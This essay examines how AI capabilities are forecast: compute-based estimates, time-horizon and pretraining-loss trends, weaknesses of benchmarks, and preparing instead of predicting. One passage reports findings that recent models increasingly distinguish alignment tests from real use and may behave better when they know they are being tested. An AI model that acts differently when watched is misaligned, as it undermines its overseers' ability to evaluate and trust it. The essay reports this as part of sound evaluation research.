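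That is what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, it assumed that effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the real figure was about 10.7-fold. Suppose that the distance to cover from 2020 was twelve powers of ten, and that growth was steady. It would take

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years,

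which is the difference between 2042 and 2032.

Most of the error came from the estimate of how fast researchers would find more efficient methods. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%, thinking that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on AI in general, and noted that there was "massive room for judgment". The actual gain was about 200%. The most important number in the forecast therefore still depended on intuition about the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph.

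Yudkowsky also expected an entirely new approach to invalidate the calculation, but none had by early 2026. The brain comparison at least gave forecasters a starting estimate they could correct. Erdil recommends using it alongside trends, and points out that it may be the only information available for tasks AI can't do at all.

### Extending a trend

Where AI can already do part of a task, a forecaster can measure its progress and extrapolate the trend without deciding how hard the task is. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes such a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. The forecast was raised to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February the best estimate was already about 12 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra could finish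 tasks of about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the result was near the top of the forecast range.

A larger failure came from a measure that has little to do with how hard tasks are for people. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a set of the company's own code, and about 0.76 for a later model, which began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 40% (e^−0.91) to 47% (e^−0.76).

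Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In the nine months to November, the second line falls by

0.75 × 0.156 ≈ 0.117,

which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Anyone extending the first line in February would have expected that much progress in 2031.

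What to expect next depends on why the line bent. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research all at once. OpenAI mostly agrees, crediting long-term research and investment in computing, and says AI's own help played a smaller part. If so, progress may slow once the company has used up the backlog, whereas it may continue at this pace if AI is increasingly doing the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also reports Toby Ord's concern that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss.

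OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or in roughly three to four years at the old one. A forecaster has to judge which rate to use, because the graph alone isn't enough to decide.

Nobody could work out what a model would be able to do from even a perfect forecast of its loss. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but by Lee's figures GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes and GPT-5.2's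 was about six hours.

Time horizons are closer to what people care about, but they depend on which tasks are chosen. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, while people at work often have to decide what needs doing. Naam adds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extending METR's trend would imply. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* found that in an earlier set of METR's tasks, 11 of 35 groups had published solutions that models might have seen in training, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public.

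Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on the test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, although other measures did. Models get only five attempts at each problem on that test, without outside tools, and developers have not recently trained them for such conditions. A forecaster who trusts one measure over another is judging which better resembles the work in question, and may well be relying on which one feels more like real thinking.

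### Testing the systems themselves

People who only want to know what a system can do now can test it instead of forecasting. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants would have seen ChatGPT fail a fifth of easy problems if they had tested it on a few hundred, whatever they had assumed about clever students.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. Failing a test can also mislead, since the same model may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or human feedback.

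An average score also says little about rare mistakes. A system that fails one time in 100 has a

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen cases without a single failure. Testers who need to rule out rare failures therefore go looking for them, by rewording questions, adding irrelevant details like the five small kiwis, or trying unusual cases. This can turn up in an afternoon a mistake that random testing would miss for months. It can't show how common the mistake is, because the testers chose the cases that seemed most likely to produce it.

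Such a search covers only the failures somebody thought to look for. Testers who assume that AI will find easy tasks easy may skip them, and so bring human projection back into a procedure meant to replace it. Testers can miss new abilities just as easily. OpenAI admits that "we may not be testing for them today" when discussing the abilities it expects next. Testers could reduce this problem by drawing tasks at random from records of real work, including dull tasks, instead of choosing whatever seems revealing.

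Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 36 tests of ability with 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because the situation looked fake. Good behaviour in something a model recognises as a test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

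### Preparing instead of predicting

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan suggests that people can prepare for AI's abilities without predicting them, because even important inventions spread slowly. People want forecasts because they assume that a breakthrough will change society almost immediately, but electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments plenty of time to work out how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs. Governments mostly wasted that time, and some people now want to ban the cars.

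The advice is good for technology that already works in prototype, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how hard driving is. But it still depends on a forecast. Narayanan wants societies to adapt to technology they know is coming, and says there was little reason to doubt that self-driving cars would eventually work. Someone had to make that judgement in about 2010, when other technologies looked just as promising.

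A more serious problem is that some abilities matter before many people use them. An AI system that finds security flaws can help one group attack millions of computers whose owners have never adopted AI. A system that speeds up AI research can matter even if only the company that built it uses it. That seems to be happening at Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and the acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that the company has not released, so the public could not have watched it happen. Narayanan doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at open-ended research, but an assistant can speed up research without being better than the researchers.

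How much the date of a new ability matters therefore depends on how it would be used. In the forecast with a range of 2.7 to 37 years, an ability that needs another 20 years to spread would be widely used in about 23 to 57 years, and even the early end leaves time to change laws and retrain workers. But if a single company or attacker can use it on the first day, the 19% chance that it arrives within five years is a good reason to start preparing now.
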